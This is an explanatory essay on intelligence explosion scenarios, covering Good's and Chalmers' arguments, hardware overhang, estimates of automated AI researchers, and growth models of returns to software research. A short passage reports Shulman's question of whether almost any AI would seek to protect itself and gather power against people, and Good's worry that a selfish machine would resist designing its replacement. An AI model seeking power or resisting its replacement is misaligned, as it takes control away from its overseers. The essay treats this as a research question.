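# Arms control and growth limits in intelligence explosion scenarios

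## What is an intelligence explosion?

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing acceleration in artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems improve AI research, which produces better systems that improve the research further, until machines far exceed people at most intellectual work. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) described the starting point as AI programs that can replace people in almost every field, including AI research, so that AIs design their own successors and technology advances much faster. Many writers call this "the singularity", though that term also covers vaguer ideas about accelerating change.

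For decades the idea was discussed mostly outside universities, by futurists, science fiction writers and a few computer scientists. AI companies now use their systems to write code and run experiments for the next ones, economists build growth models of the process, and researchers debate whether states could slow an intelligence explosion.

### Good's argument and the gap in it

The British statistician I. J. Good set out the idea twice in the 1960s. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the cost, they build a second to match a human baby, then, for a little more money, a third to match the baby Newton. They teach the third machine how it works and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected an "explosive development in science" to follow,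 and guessed that it would happen in 1978. He acknowledged that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, which would leave computers merely very useful for jobs such as translation and looking things up, but he thought this unlikely.

The better-known version came three years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued in four steps:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far surpasses every human, however clever, at all intellectual activities.
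2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good concluded that people would not need to invent anything more after the first such machine, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later writers often leave out this condition.

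The first three steps are hard to dispute because they follow almost from the definition, but the fourth does not follow from them. The four steps leave out that the process repeats, which Good assumed elsewhere in the paper, where he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all later ones. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2010 paper by Yudkowsky, Salamon, Carl Shulman and colleagues, includes repetition in the argument: machines that have made themselves smarter would find still more ways to improve. But repetition is not enough to establish the fourth step either, because the gains may shrink with each round.

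The philosopher David Chalmers identified the argument's weak point in *The Singularity* (2010). His version goes from human-level AI to AI above the human level, and then to superintelligence, which he defined as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The step to superintelligence depends on the proportionality thesis, that any increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis holds and each generation of machines is 10% more capable than the one before, capability passes ten times its starting level after 25 generations and a hundred times after 49. Suppose instead that the first gain is 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine still designs a better one, as Good said, but the total improvement never exceeds about 21%.

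Chalmers thought the thesis plausible because small differences in human ability seem to produce large differences in results. His example was Alan Turing, who was not vastly cleverer than other people on any ordinary scale but whose work led to the computer. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, is much more doubtful, largely because good ideas tend to get harder to find. The standard example, given in the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, is computer chips. From 1971 to 2014, chip capacity doubled roughly every two years, but the productivity of the research behind it fell eighteen-fold, and the industry kept up the pace only by adding far more money and people.

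That figure is evidence against Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but it is weaker evidence against an explosion itself. The chip industry had to recruit its extra researchers from outside, whereas an AI that does research adds to its own workforce each time it improves. An explosion therefore depends on whether the research workforce grows faster than the problems get harder, which Good did not address in his argument.

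It is also unclear which abilities would grow explosively. Chalmers pointed out that a machine might keep improving its programming ability without getting better at solving scientific or social problems. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model this possibility by separating "narrow" abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" abilities, which matter to the rest of the economy. They expect narrow abilities to accelerate first, in work such as software and mathematics where a computer can quickly check the answer.

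### Compute and algorithmic efficiency

How fast an intelligence explosion could go depends heavily on computing power, or "compute". AI developers use it in three ways. Training compute is used to make a model, with thousands of chips running for weeks or months while the model adjusts to its data. Experimental compute is used to test research ideas, mostly in training runs whose results customers never see. Inference compute is used to run the finished model, whether it is answering a member of the public or working as a researcher inside the company.

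Experiments take up a surprisingly large share of research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its 2024 research and development compute on final training runs and the other 90% on experiments. Inference is the fastest-changing use. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend in total on inference for research, which makes it hard to measure how much research labor AIs provide.

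Algorithmic efficiency matters as much as the number of chips. It measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of AI performance. If a developer can reach the same performance with a third of the compute, its efficiency has tripled without adding any chips. Cunningham and colleagues track efficiency by the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Better algorithms cut that time by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 times a year. Other estimates range from 1.5 to 10 times a year, depending on the scale of the models and how much of the development process each estimate counts.

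For a company with a fixed stock of chips, a gain like this provides much of the benefit of adding new chips. If AI systems can find such gains themselves, they can in effect expand their own hardware.

### Three feedback loops

AI can feed back into its own progress by three main routes.

- AI improves software. Models find better training methods, better data or more efficient code, developers use these to make a more capable or cheaper model, and that model looks for the next improvement.
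- AI improves chips. Models help to design better processors or better tools for manufacturing them, and the new chips train and run stronger models.
- AI earns money. Better models bring in more revenue, companies spend it on more chips and more data, and these produce better models again.

The third route requires customers but no AI researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is clearly under way within individual firms. According to figures they cite, AI companies' revenue is growing around threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. However, outside investors currently fund most of the spending, so the loop depends partly on what they expect AI to earn later.

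The software loop is the fastest because each trip round it takes the least time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which the research group Forethought published in August 2026, calls this time the loop's "generation time", a term borrowed from the study of populations and epidemics. Feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker works the same way. Each round of amplification has to wait for the sound to reach the microphone, so if the two are thirty metres apart, the volume climbs in steps of about a tenth of a second. When the microphone is closer, the steps are shorter and the volume climbs faster.

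In the software loop, an improvement such as a better training method is a set of instructions, so a company can copy it to every chip it owns on the day it is ready. Running the experiments and training the next model takes weeks or months, or less if the improvement is to the tools around a model rather than the model itself. A better chip design has to be manufactured, perhaps in a factory that someone must first build or refit. Money has to come in from customers or investors before a company can spend it on data centres, which also need land, power and construction crews. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their main calculation partly because they expect them to be slower.

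This is why so much of the debate concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which all the progress comes from better algorithms, data and training methods while the stock of hardware stays fixed. This version could happen with the least notice, but it is not necessarily the strongest. A fast loop can slow down if research needs ever more compute for experiments, which the slower loops would supply. In Cunningham and colleagues' full model, the revenue loop could even sustain an acceleration on its own by paying for more training compute and data.

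### Automation and acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between AI research being automatable and AI progress accelerating in a self-sustaining way. They call AI research automatable when AI systems can make technical improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, unaided and at the same cost. Acceleration is self-sustaining when AI keeps improving at a rising rate even though nobody adds human researchers, chips or any other outside input. In their view, the common assumption that an explosion must begin on the day AI can do all of AI research conflates the two.

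Automation can happen without self-sustaining acceleration. If a bank replaces all its clerks with software, its savings accounts still earn the same interest as before. Self-sustaining acceleration is more like a savings account whose interest rate rises with its balance, without new deposits. If the account pays 3% at £1,000, 4% at £2,000 and 5% at £4,000, each doubling takes less time than the last. An account with a fixed rate also grows without limit, but every doubling takes the same amount of time.

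A company could automate its whole research staff and see one large jump in the speed of progress, then slow down again as problems get harder or compute runs short. Progress could also start to feed itself while people still do part of the work, if each improvement in AI raises the output of people and AI together by enough. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the threshold for this and find, with considerable uncertainty, that AI development in 2026 is below it but getting closer.

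Some writers reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in a finite time. Certain equations have this property, but probably no one expects it of real machines. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that it could happen only if the time needed to produce each new generation shrank towards zero, and no laboratory can train a model instantly. Chalmers used the term more loosely, for a process in which machines improve their successors until they are far beyond people and may then level off. The looser sense is more useful for most purposes, because a government facing AI that had become a hundred times more capable in a year would have much the same problem even if growth eventually levelled off.

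### Shulman's three questions

Carl Shulman, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, wrote or co-wrote three papers on intelligence explosions in 2009 and 2010. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) asked whether states could agree to slow the process, and how far the history of nuclear weapons is a guide to controlling software. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) asked what happens if cheap computing power arrives well before anyone knows how to write the software for human-level AI. In another 2010 paper, Shulman asked whether an AI with almost any goal would be driven to protect itself and gather resources, and when that would bring it into conflict with people.

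If better software alone can carry AI from the human level to far beyond it on existing chips, a treaty that counts new chips and data centres comes too late, and governments may have only months of warning. If progress stalls without more hardware, governments have something large, expensive and visible to inspect, and more time to inspect it. Much depends on hardware overhang, the computing power that already exists beyond what the first human-level AI needs. *Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010), a blog post about Sandberg's joint work with Shulman, argued that an explosion that comes early is likely to be slower and more predictable than one that comes late.

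In 1962, Good wanted a single machine under United Nations control because he feared that several would come into conflict. But he also hoped that an American and a Russian machine might meet at a summit and decide to merge.

People might also decide not to go ahead. Chalmers called this a "motivational defeater", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create more intelligent ones. War, accidents and resource shortages can do that too, but he thought the most likely obstacle was a lack of will. People might lose the wish to build such machines, or governments might prevent it by law, money or force. Good had worried that a selfish machine would not want to design its own replacement either, and suggested letting it improve itself instead. There are already small signs of human reluctance. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20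 American data centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition. Opposing a local data centre is very different from deciding against superintelligence, but it does slow the supply of compute.

Chalmers doubted that prevention could last indefinitely, partly because of a conversation at West Point, the American military academy. He asked cadets and staff whether their government might try to stop the development of human-level AI because of the risks. They agreed that it would not, since stopping would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. That reasoning holds if advanced AI does what its owners want, so that a state need only fear its rival's AI. Shulman's question about drives concerns the possibility that almost any such system would seek power for itself. In that case, each state has as much to fear from its own AI as from its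 rival's, and they have a common reason to hold back.

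## Would spare hardware make an intelligence explosion sudden?

In the late twentieth century, the roboticist Hans Moravec, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge and others made well-known forecasts of human-level AI that started from the falling price of computer hardware. In 2010 Shulman and Sandberg asked what would happen if these forecasters were right about hardware but too optimistic about software.

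### The hardware argument

Sandberg set out the reasoning behind the forecasts in *Why early singularities are softer*:

1. Moore's law, the regular doubling of what a computer chip can do, will make processors as powerful as a human brain cheap by about 2040.
2. Once such processors are cheap, researchers will need at most 30 years to build human-level AI.
3. AI at that level will set off an intelligence explosion.
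4. So the explosion will come by 2070.

The conference paper has a slightly faster version, in which the software follows cheap hardware within two decades and human-level AI arrives before 2060.

Sandberg thought step 1 pretty plausible and step 3 moderately so. Critics, including Chalmers, usually attack step 2, because people can own a fast computer without knowing what program to run on it. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) attributes the period's optimism to a belief that a single computer would match the brain's raw power within 20 to 30 years and that "software will not lag far behind". Some of the forecasters had doubts about this. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge thought it probably foolish to expect human-level AI before the hardware matched the brain, but he also expected the software to be "a tricky process" with many false starts.

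Shulman and Sandberg found some evidence that better hardware had improved AI. Faster machines had improved chess programs, text processing and computer vision, and had let researchers use larger datasets. But better software had often brought larger improvements, and the overall gains seemed small relative to the growth in hardware. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically.

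Their explanation was that AI depends on rare insights, which more money and people do little to speed up. Sandberg doubted that 10,000 people working for one year could beat 1,000 people working for ten. Experiments also take time to design and run, and researchers often cannot choose the next step until they have the results.

The billionfold figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. No scale measures how much more intelligent machines became between 1970 and 2010, and the figure covers hardware in general, not the computing power devoted to any single AI system. When developers later concentrated much more compute on single systems, the systems improved greatly. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the compute behind notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 times as much to train GPT-4 as to train GPT-2. GPT-2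 produced grammatical but mostly meaningless text, while GPT-4 could answer sophisticated questions about science and law. Better algorithms contributed too, but step 2 has held up better than its critics expected.

### Early and gradual, or late and sudden

Shulman and Sandberg's own argument does not depend on who is right about step 2. They asked how much spare computing power would exist when the first human-level AI appeared, since its makers could use it to run more copies, faster copies or a larger version.

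If hardware is the limit, researchers already know roughly what to build and are waiting for machines powerful enough to run it. The best-funded project will switch the AI on as soon as it can afford enough hardware, so the AI will take up nearly all of that project's computing power. Running more copies will require more hardware, so the explosion will at first grow only about as fast as Moore's law.

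If software is the limit, hardware passes the human level and keeps improving for years while researchers search for the missing ideas. By the time they find them, the hardware overhang is large, and the AI's makers can immediately run a great many copies.

A hypothetical example shows how much these cases differ. Suppose one copy of a human-level AI needs 1,000 of today's chips, the richest laboratory can afford exactly that many, and the computing power its budget buys doubles every two years.

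- **Hardware is the limit.** The laboratory starts its AI today and has one copy on day one. It has two copies after two years and about 1,000 after twenty.
- **Software is the limit.** The laboratory has the chips today but nobody works out the program for another twenty years. By then the same budget buys about 1,000 times as much computing power, so the laboratory has about 1,000 copies on day one.

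A laboratory might use spare hardware to run an AI faster rather than to run more copies of it. Salamon (2011) pointed out that software minds, unlike brains, can think faster when they move to faster hardware. An AI running at 1,000 times human speed would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. However, spreading a program over more chips does not always make it faster.

Sandberg concluded that optimists about software should expect an early and fairly gentle explosion, and pessimists a late and very sharp one. He thought it hard to argue coherently for an explosion that was both late and smooth. His conclusion makes slow progress in AI less reassuring, because if software is the limiting factor, spare hardware accumulates in the meantime.

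He worried about the late case mainly because few people would be ready for it. After a long run of disappointments, a breakthrough would leave little time to make the AI docile, and whoever moved first would gain a large advantage by cutting corners on safety. There might also be many contenders, since in the example a group with a thousandth of the richest laboratory's budget could run its own copy. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives this as a reason why an overhang is undesirable, and suggests that large AI companies might reduce the danger by spending heavily on hardware, so that the first to succeed is a visible organisation with money for safety work. However, the spending might also bring advanced AI sooner.

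Sandberg suggested building institutions in advance, slowing Moore's law, or speeding up work on brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and running it as software. He saw problems with all three. Governments have little reason to maintain expensive protections against something that looks unlikely, and he asked who would want to slow Moore's law. Brain emulation could also stall on neuroscience while hardware improved, which would recreate the overhang.

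The argument for a sharp explosion is in tension with its own explanation of why AI comes late, which is that insights are rare and extra researchers barely speed them up. The thousand AI copies running on day one would also be extra researchers. If 10,000 people cannot do in a year what 1,000 do in ten, a sudden influx of human-level AIs should run into the same difficulty, and they would also have to wait for experiments to finish. Faster or cleverer copies would help more than additional ones. Spare hardware therefore guarantees a sudden jump in the number of researchers, but not an equal jump in progress.

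### Training costs far more than running

The 2010 argument covers only the computing power needed to run an AI, not the computing power needed to create it. That was natural when people imagined human-level AI as a very demanding program or a simulated brain. But training a modern system takes much more computing power than running one copy of it.

Language models process and generate text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Producing one token takes about two arithmetic operations for each parameter in use. Training on one token takes about six, because the computer must also calculate how to change each parameter. Training a model on a given amount of text therefore takes about as much computation as generating three times that amount.

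Suppose a company trains a model on 10 trillion tokens over 100 days. The same chips could then generate about 30 trillion tokens in another 100 days, or 300 billion a day. If an automated researcher generates a million tokens in a working day, the company could run 300,000 of them. Chips are usually less efficient at generating tokens than at training, so the real number might be several times lower, but it would still be in the tens of thousands.

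The number of copies a developer can run on its training chips grows with the size of the model. A model ten times larger takes about ten times as much computation to run, but developers normally train it on about ten times as much text as well, so training takes about a hundred times as much computation. To still finish training in 100 days, they need a hundred times as many chips, which can then run ten times as many copies of the larger model as the original chips could run of the smaller one.

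Early AI no longer implies a gentle start, because a company that can only just afford to train the first human-level AI will own enough chips to run a very large number of copies. AI companies have reached their present systems largely by spending on compute, much as the hardware-limited case would suggest. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading companies are deploying more capital, as a share of American output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. In 2010 this looked like the route on which the first human-level AI would have no spare hardware.

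### How many automated researchers?

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that soon after AI can do every part of AI research, developers will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Two more recent calculations put the number of automated researchers in the millions by dividing the tokens a company can produce in a day by the tokens that correspond to one person's working day.

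In October 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, published *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*. It estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and used around 44% of them to run finished models. It combined this with figures on ChatGPT's traffic to get about 19 trillion tokens a day. It then estimated how many tokens make up a day's work in two ways, one based on the speed of human thought and the other on the number of tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks that take people a known time. Chan and colleagues followed the same general method, using tests of AI research tasks.

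| Calculation | Tokens a day | Tokens for one working day | Digital workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, speed of human thought | 19 trillion | 240,000 | about 80 million |
| Epoch AI, software tasks | 19 trillion | 0.8 to 8 million | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Chan and colleagues, AI research tasks | 10 trillion | 500,000 | about 20 million |

Epoch AI's overall estimate was 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Chan and colleagues give a range of 2 million to 200 million. The two results agree fairly well, but they use the same method, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. An older method gives a far lower answer. If a human brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, the computation OpenAI had available for running models would equal that of only about 100,000 brains.

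A company could use most of its chips to serve customers and still multiply its research workforce many times over by running AI researchers on the rest. Epoch AI put the total staff of the leading AI companies at around 10,000, and not all of them are researchers.

The weakest assumption in these calculations is that an expert-level AI researcher will cost about as much to run as today's models. The first ones may cost far more. Developers can often improve a model's performance by letting it reason for longer or by running many attempts and keeping the best. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that such techniques can replace a tenfold increase in training compute with a somewhat more than tenfold increase in running compute. A company in a hurry has a strong reason to make that trade, even though its first expert-level system would then be very expensive to run.

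If each automated researcher needed 1,000 times as many tokens as Chan and colleagues assume, their 20 million researchers would shrink to 20,000. The start would look more like the gentle case of 2010, though probably not for long. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the cost of running a model of fixed ability falls about tenfold a year. At that rate, the same spending would support 20 million again after three years. Part of the fall comes from cheaper chips, so this would take somewhat longer on fixed hardware. Computing power for running models is also growing about 2.5-fold a year, so the two trends together could make the "AI population" grow 25-fold a year.

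A count of AI workers also doesn't show which tasks they cannot do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes efficiency, the output per unit of compute on tasks that AI can already perform, from capability, the share of tasks that AI can perform. Spare chips multiply output on the tasks AI can do but add nothing directly on the others. Epoch AI likewise cautions that its figure of 7 million workers applies only to jobs that current systems can do. Chan and colleagues add that even a very large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

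### What is left of the 2010 argument

Shulman and Sandberg correctly argued that the computing power left over when human-level AI arrives matters a great deal, but they were wrong to expect little of it if heavy spending on hardware brought AI early. Their main reassurance was that an early intelligence explosion would start gradually. Without that, an early explosion is more dangerous than they thought.

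Part of the soft start remains, however. A company that has stretched its budget to train one model has plenty of chips for running copies, but not enough to train a model ten times the size. To do that, it must buy more hardware or find better algorithms, and how far it can get with algorithms alone depends on the returns to software research. The copies will also compete with experiments for the same chips.

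Shortages of electricity and buildings can also delay an intelligence explosion. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models "physical headroom", the ratio of the computing capacity that infrastructure can support to the capacity that human-level AI requires, measured when the software is ready. In the model, infrastructure stays ahead of the software with a headroom of eight. If headroom were below one, the software for human-level AI would exist before anyone had enough power and cooling to use it.

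AI is taking over research one task at a time, and companies are using their spare capacity along the way. This doesn't fit the 2010 argument, in which human-level AI is either absent or present and its arrival on a single "day one" releases the whole surplus at once. Eth and Davidson note that once AI can do 95% of research tasks, human researchers can all move to the remaining 5%, which would then get 20 times as much human effort as before. Much of the speed-up could therefore come before full automation. There may still be a jump at the end if the last few tasks were holding everything else back and millions of AIs can suddenly do them.

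Even then, the people who expect the largest workforces do not expect progress to speed up in proportion. Eth and Davidson roughly guessed that full automation would cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two months, a three- to sixfold speedup from a workforce many times larger. Any further acceleration would have to come from the feedback loop. A later paper, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), gives a probability of about 60% that such an explosion would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one. That would be very fast by any government's standards, but slower than the near-instant explosion Sandberg feared.

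A late, sudden explosion remains possible if current methods stall just short of what research requires and the missing idea takes years to find. The surplus could build up faster than in 2010, because companies are now buying many more chips as well as better ones. If the computing power available for running models grew 2.5-fold a year, it would increase about a hundredfold in five years. If it doubled every two years, the same increase would take more than thirteen years. A long stall would probably deter investors and slow the build-up, but the chips already bought would still be available when somebody found the idea.

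## When could software progress sustain itself on fixed hardware?

On fixed hardware, software progress keeps speeding up only if the automated workforce grows faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model in which all progress comes from writing papers. At first, the laboratory's chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers.

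Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the one before. The second doubling needs six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The third needs 18 papers, which four researchers write in four and a half months. The workforce doubles each time but the work triples, so progress slows.

Now suppose each doubling needs only one and a half times as many papers as the last. The second doubling needs three papers and takes a month and a half. The third needs four and a half papers and takes just over a month. Each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. If the pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

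Research gets harder in both versions. The dividing line is where each doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the last. The workforce also doubles, so each doubling takes the same amount of time.

### The growth equation

Economists describe the same race with an equation from a 1995 model of innovation by Charles Jones. In the notation of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, it is:

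rate of progress = δ R<sup>λ</sup> A<sup>1−β</sup>

- **A** is the level of the technology, here the efficiency of AI software.
- **R** is the research input, such as the number of researchers at work.
- **λ** (lambda) measures how well research divides among many workers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work.
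- **β** (beta) measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as the technology advances.
- **δ** (delta) is a constant that sets the overall speed. It has no effect on whether progress speeds up or slows down.

The rate of progress is the amount by which A rises in a given time. Percentage growth is more useful, because going from 1 to 2 doubles the technology and going from 100 to 101 barely changes it. Dividing both sides by A gives:

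growth rate = δ R<sup>λ</sup> A<sup>−β</sup>

If the number of researchers stays fixed, the growth rate falls as A rises. With β = 0.5, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 1.41, so each doubling takes 41% longer than the last. Human researchers can keep the growth rate steady only by recruiting more people.

Once AI does all the research, better software does the recruiting. Doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives:

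growth rate = constant × A<sup>λ−β</sup>

If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as the software improves. If λ is smaller, growth slows, and if the two are equal, the software keeps doubling at regular intervals. The ratio λ/β is called r, the returns to software research, so progress accelerates when r is above 1. In the toy model, r is about 1.7 in the fast version and 0.63 in the slow one.

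Two examples with β = 0.5 fall on either side of the threshold. In both, doubling efficiency makes further improvements 1.41 times as hard to find. With λ = 0.6, the doubled workforce is 1.52 times as productive, so the next doubling takes about 93% as long (1.41/1.52). With λ = 0.4, the doubled workforce is only 1.32 times as productive, so the next doubling takes about 7% longer.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 |
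|---|---|---|
| Returns to software research (r) | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 93% | 107% |
| Time for the first ten doublings | 7.5 times the first | 14 times the first |
| Length of the eleventh doubling | half the first | twice the first |
| Time for endless doublings | about 15 times the first | no limit |

The doublings can continue forever only in the mathematics. A fixed stock of chips can do only so much, so r must eventually fall below 1.

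Progress with r above 1 takes a while to diverge from progress with r below 1. If the first doubling takes a month, software improves a thousandfold in seven and a half months when r is 1.2, and in 14 months when r is 0.8. A government would struggle to cope with either. Eth and Davidson describe a more extreme case where r is 0.9 but the first doubling takes only three days. The first year would then bring roughly five years of progress at the 2025 pace, and the second only about a year and a half. So progress can come in a very disruptive burst even when r is too low for the acceleration to sustain itself.

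The speed of an explosion depends on the gap between λ and β as well as their ratio, so an r above 1 does not determine it. If research divided perfectly among workers, so that λ was 1, an r of 1.2 would make each doubling take about 89% as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings would take only about nine times as long as the first. Eth and Davidson also assume λ is 1 in their examples. Starting from a doubling time of one month, an r of 3 gives further doublings in 19 days, 12 days, 7.6 days and so on. With an r of 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, which still adds up to a roughly 30-fold improvement in under a year.

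### Estimating r from past research

Researchers can estimate r without waiting for AI to take over, because the equation also applies to research by people. Suppose that efficiency and research input have both grown steadily for some years. In the equation, efficiency can grow at a constant rate only if the extra researchers exactly offset the growing difficulty. That requires λ times the growth rate of R to equal β times the growth rate of A. Rearranging gives:

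r = λ/β = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research input

If efficiency doubles every nine months and research input doubles every twelve, r is 12/9, or about 1.3. Each doubling of all the research done so far then produces about 1.3 doublings of efficiency.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* collects the published estimates. They include figures from *Estimating idea production* by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* by Ho and Whitfill (2025), and Davidson and Houlden's Forethought paper on how quick and big a software intelligence explosion would be.

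| Study | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Several fields | none given | 1 to 4 |

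Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only language models, the most relevant field, have a range entirely above 1.

The chess figure alone makes Erdil and colleagues' findings look more pessimistic than they were. Eth and Davidson report that the same research estimated returns of 1.4 for computer vision (range 0.8 to 2.4), 1.1 for linear programming, a standard method of optimisation, and 3.5 for programs that solve a class of logic problems. The chess programs did not use deep learning, which modern AI relies on, so they are a poor guide to modern systems. *GATE* (2025), a paper on Epoch AI's model of automation, summarises Erdil and colleagues' results for software as returns of about 1.25. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) judged the same evidence inconclusive, but strong enough that developers should prepare for explosive growth.

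Chan and colleagues work out what Ho and Whitfill's estimates would imply after full automation. If r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else held research back, AI progress would be ten times as fast as in 2026 within about a year and a half.

These estimates are consistent with the evidence that ideas get harder to find. Falling research productivity shows only that β is above zero, which is true in every case considered here. Whether progress can sustain itself depends on whether β is larger than λ. Chip research productivity has fallen steeply, yet Eth and Davidson cite an estimate by Davidson that r for computer hardware has historically been about 7. That figure is probably too high, because part of the improvement came from factory experience and economies of scale.

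A harder problem is that an intelligence explosion depends on the size of the automated workforce, and therefore on how much compute it takes to run a model, which the estimates mostly don't measure. The computer vision studies measure how much compute it takes to train one. The two may fall together. OpenAI found that for image recognition, training efficiency doubled every 16 months and running efficiency every 15. There is less evidence for language models.

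Efficiency figures also miss some kinds of progress. Developers improve models after the main training run, for example by training them further on particular tasks or adding tools, and some improvements let a model do things that no earlier model could do with any amount of compute. Eth and Davidson think each of these omissions could justify raising r by up to a factor of two, which gives them a range of 1 to 4. But past software progress also benefited from fast-growing hardware, and when they allow for fixed hardware they lower their best guess to about 0.5 to 2. That range straddles 1, and the adjustments that produced it are larger than the distance between most of the estimates and 1.

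Research input is no easier to measure. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues used the number of people publishing papers in the field, which doesn't measure how good those people were. Cunningham and colleagues would instead combine the growth of human researchers, experimental compute and inference compute, weighting each by its share of spending. However, published staff numbers don't separate researchers from other employees, and ordinary price indices don't suit an industry where the price of computing falls rapidly but wages don't.

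The whole method also assumes that an AI researcher contributes to progress in the same way as the people in the historical data. Even if that is right, a shortage of compute for experiments could prevent an explosion when r is above 1, as Whitfill and Wu argue in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

### Separating capability from efficiency

The argument so far has assumed that AI can do all of AI research. While people still do part of the work, doubling the number of AI researchers less than doubles useful research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore multiply r by how much algorithmic improvements raise AI capabilities and by how much those capabilities raise research effort. They calculate that the product passes the threshold when each point on an index of AI capabilities raises research productivity by at least 15%.

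In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, GovAI researcher Karthik Tadepalli objects to the way the standard equation counts researchers, because it implies that enough weak ones can always replace a strong one. In his example, the equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If that is implausible, so is the same claim about copies of a mediocre AI.

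His model, published in October 2026, splits AI research into many tasks. People can do all of them, and AI can do some. The number of human researchers and the stock of chips that runs the AI are both fixed. Software can then improve in capability, which is the share of tasks that AI can do, or in efficiency, which is the AI's output per unit of compute on those tasks.

Doing a familiar task better counts as a gain in efficiency. A model that writes better code for the same money is more efficient, even though most people would call it more capable.

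The tasks depend on each other, so a laboratory with unlimited programming but nobody to choose experiments would not produce unlimited research. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how well more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. At σ = 0, more of one task cannot replace any of another, and research goes only as fast as the scarcest task allows. Tadepalli's main calculation uses 0.61, a value borrowed from GATE, because nobody has measured σ for AI research.

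### Why efficiency and capability both have to grow

Suppose efficiency rises without limit but AI never learns to do any new tasks. The people doing the remaining tasks then set a ceiling on research:

maximum research = human researchers ÷ (human-only share of tasks)<sup>1/(1−σ)</sup>

With σ at 0.61, the exponent is about 2.6. If AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited AI labor raises research output to only about six times what people could do alone. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling is about 370 times. If σ is 0, the ceilings are two times and ten times.

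A 370-fold increase would be enormous, but it would happen only once. After that, research input would stop growing while problems kept getting harder, so progress would slow. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the activities with slower productivity growth come to account for most of the total cost.

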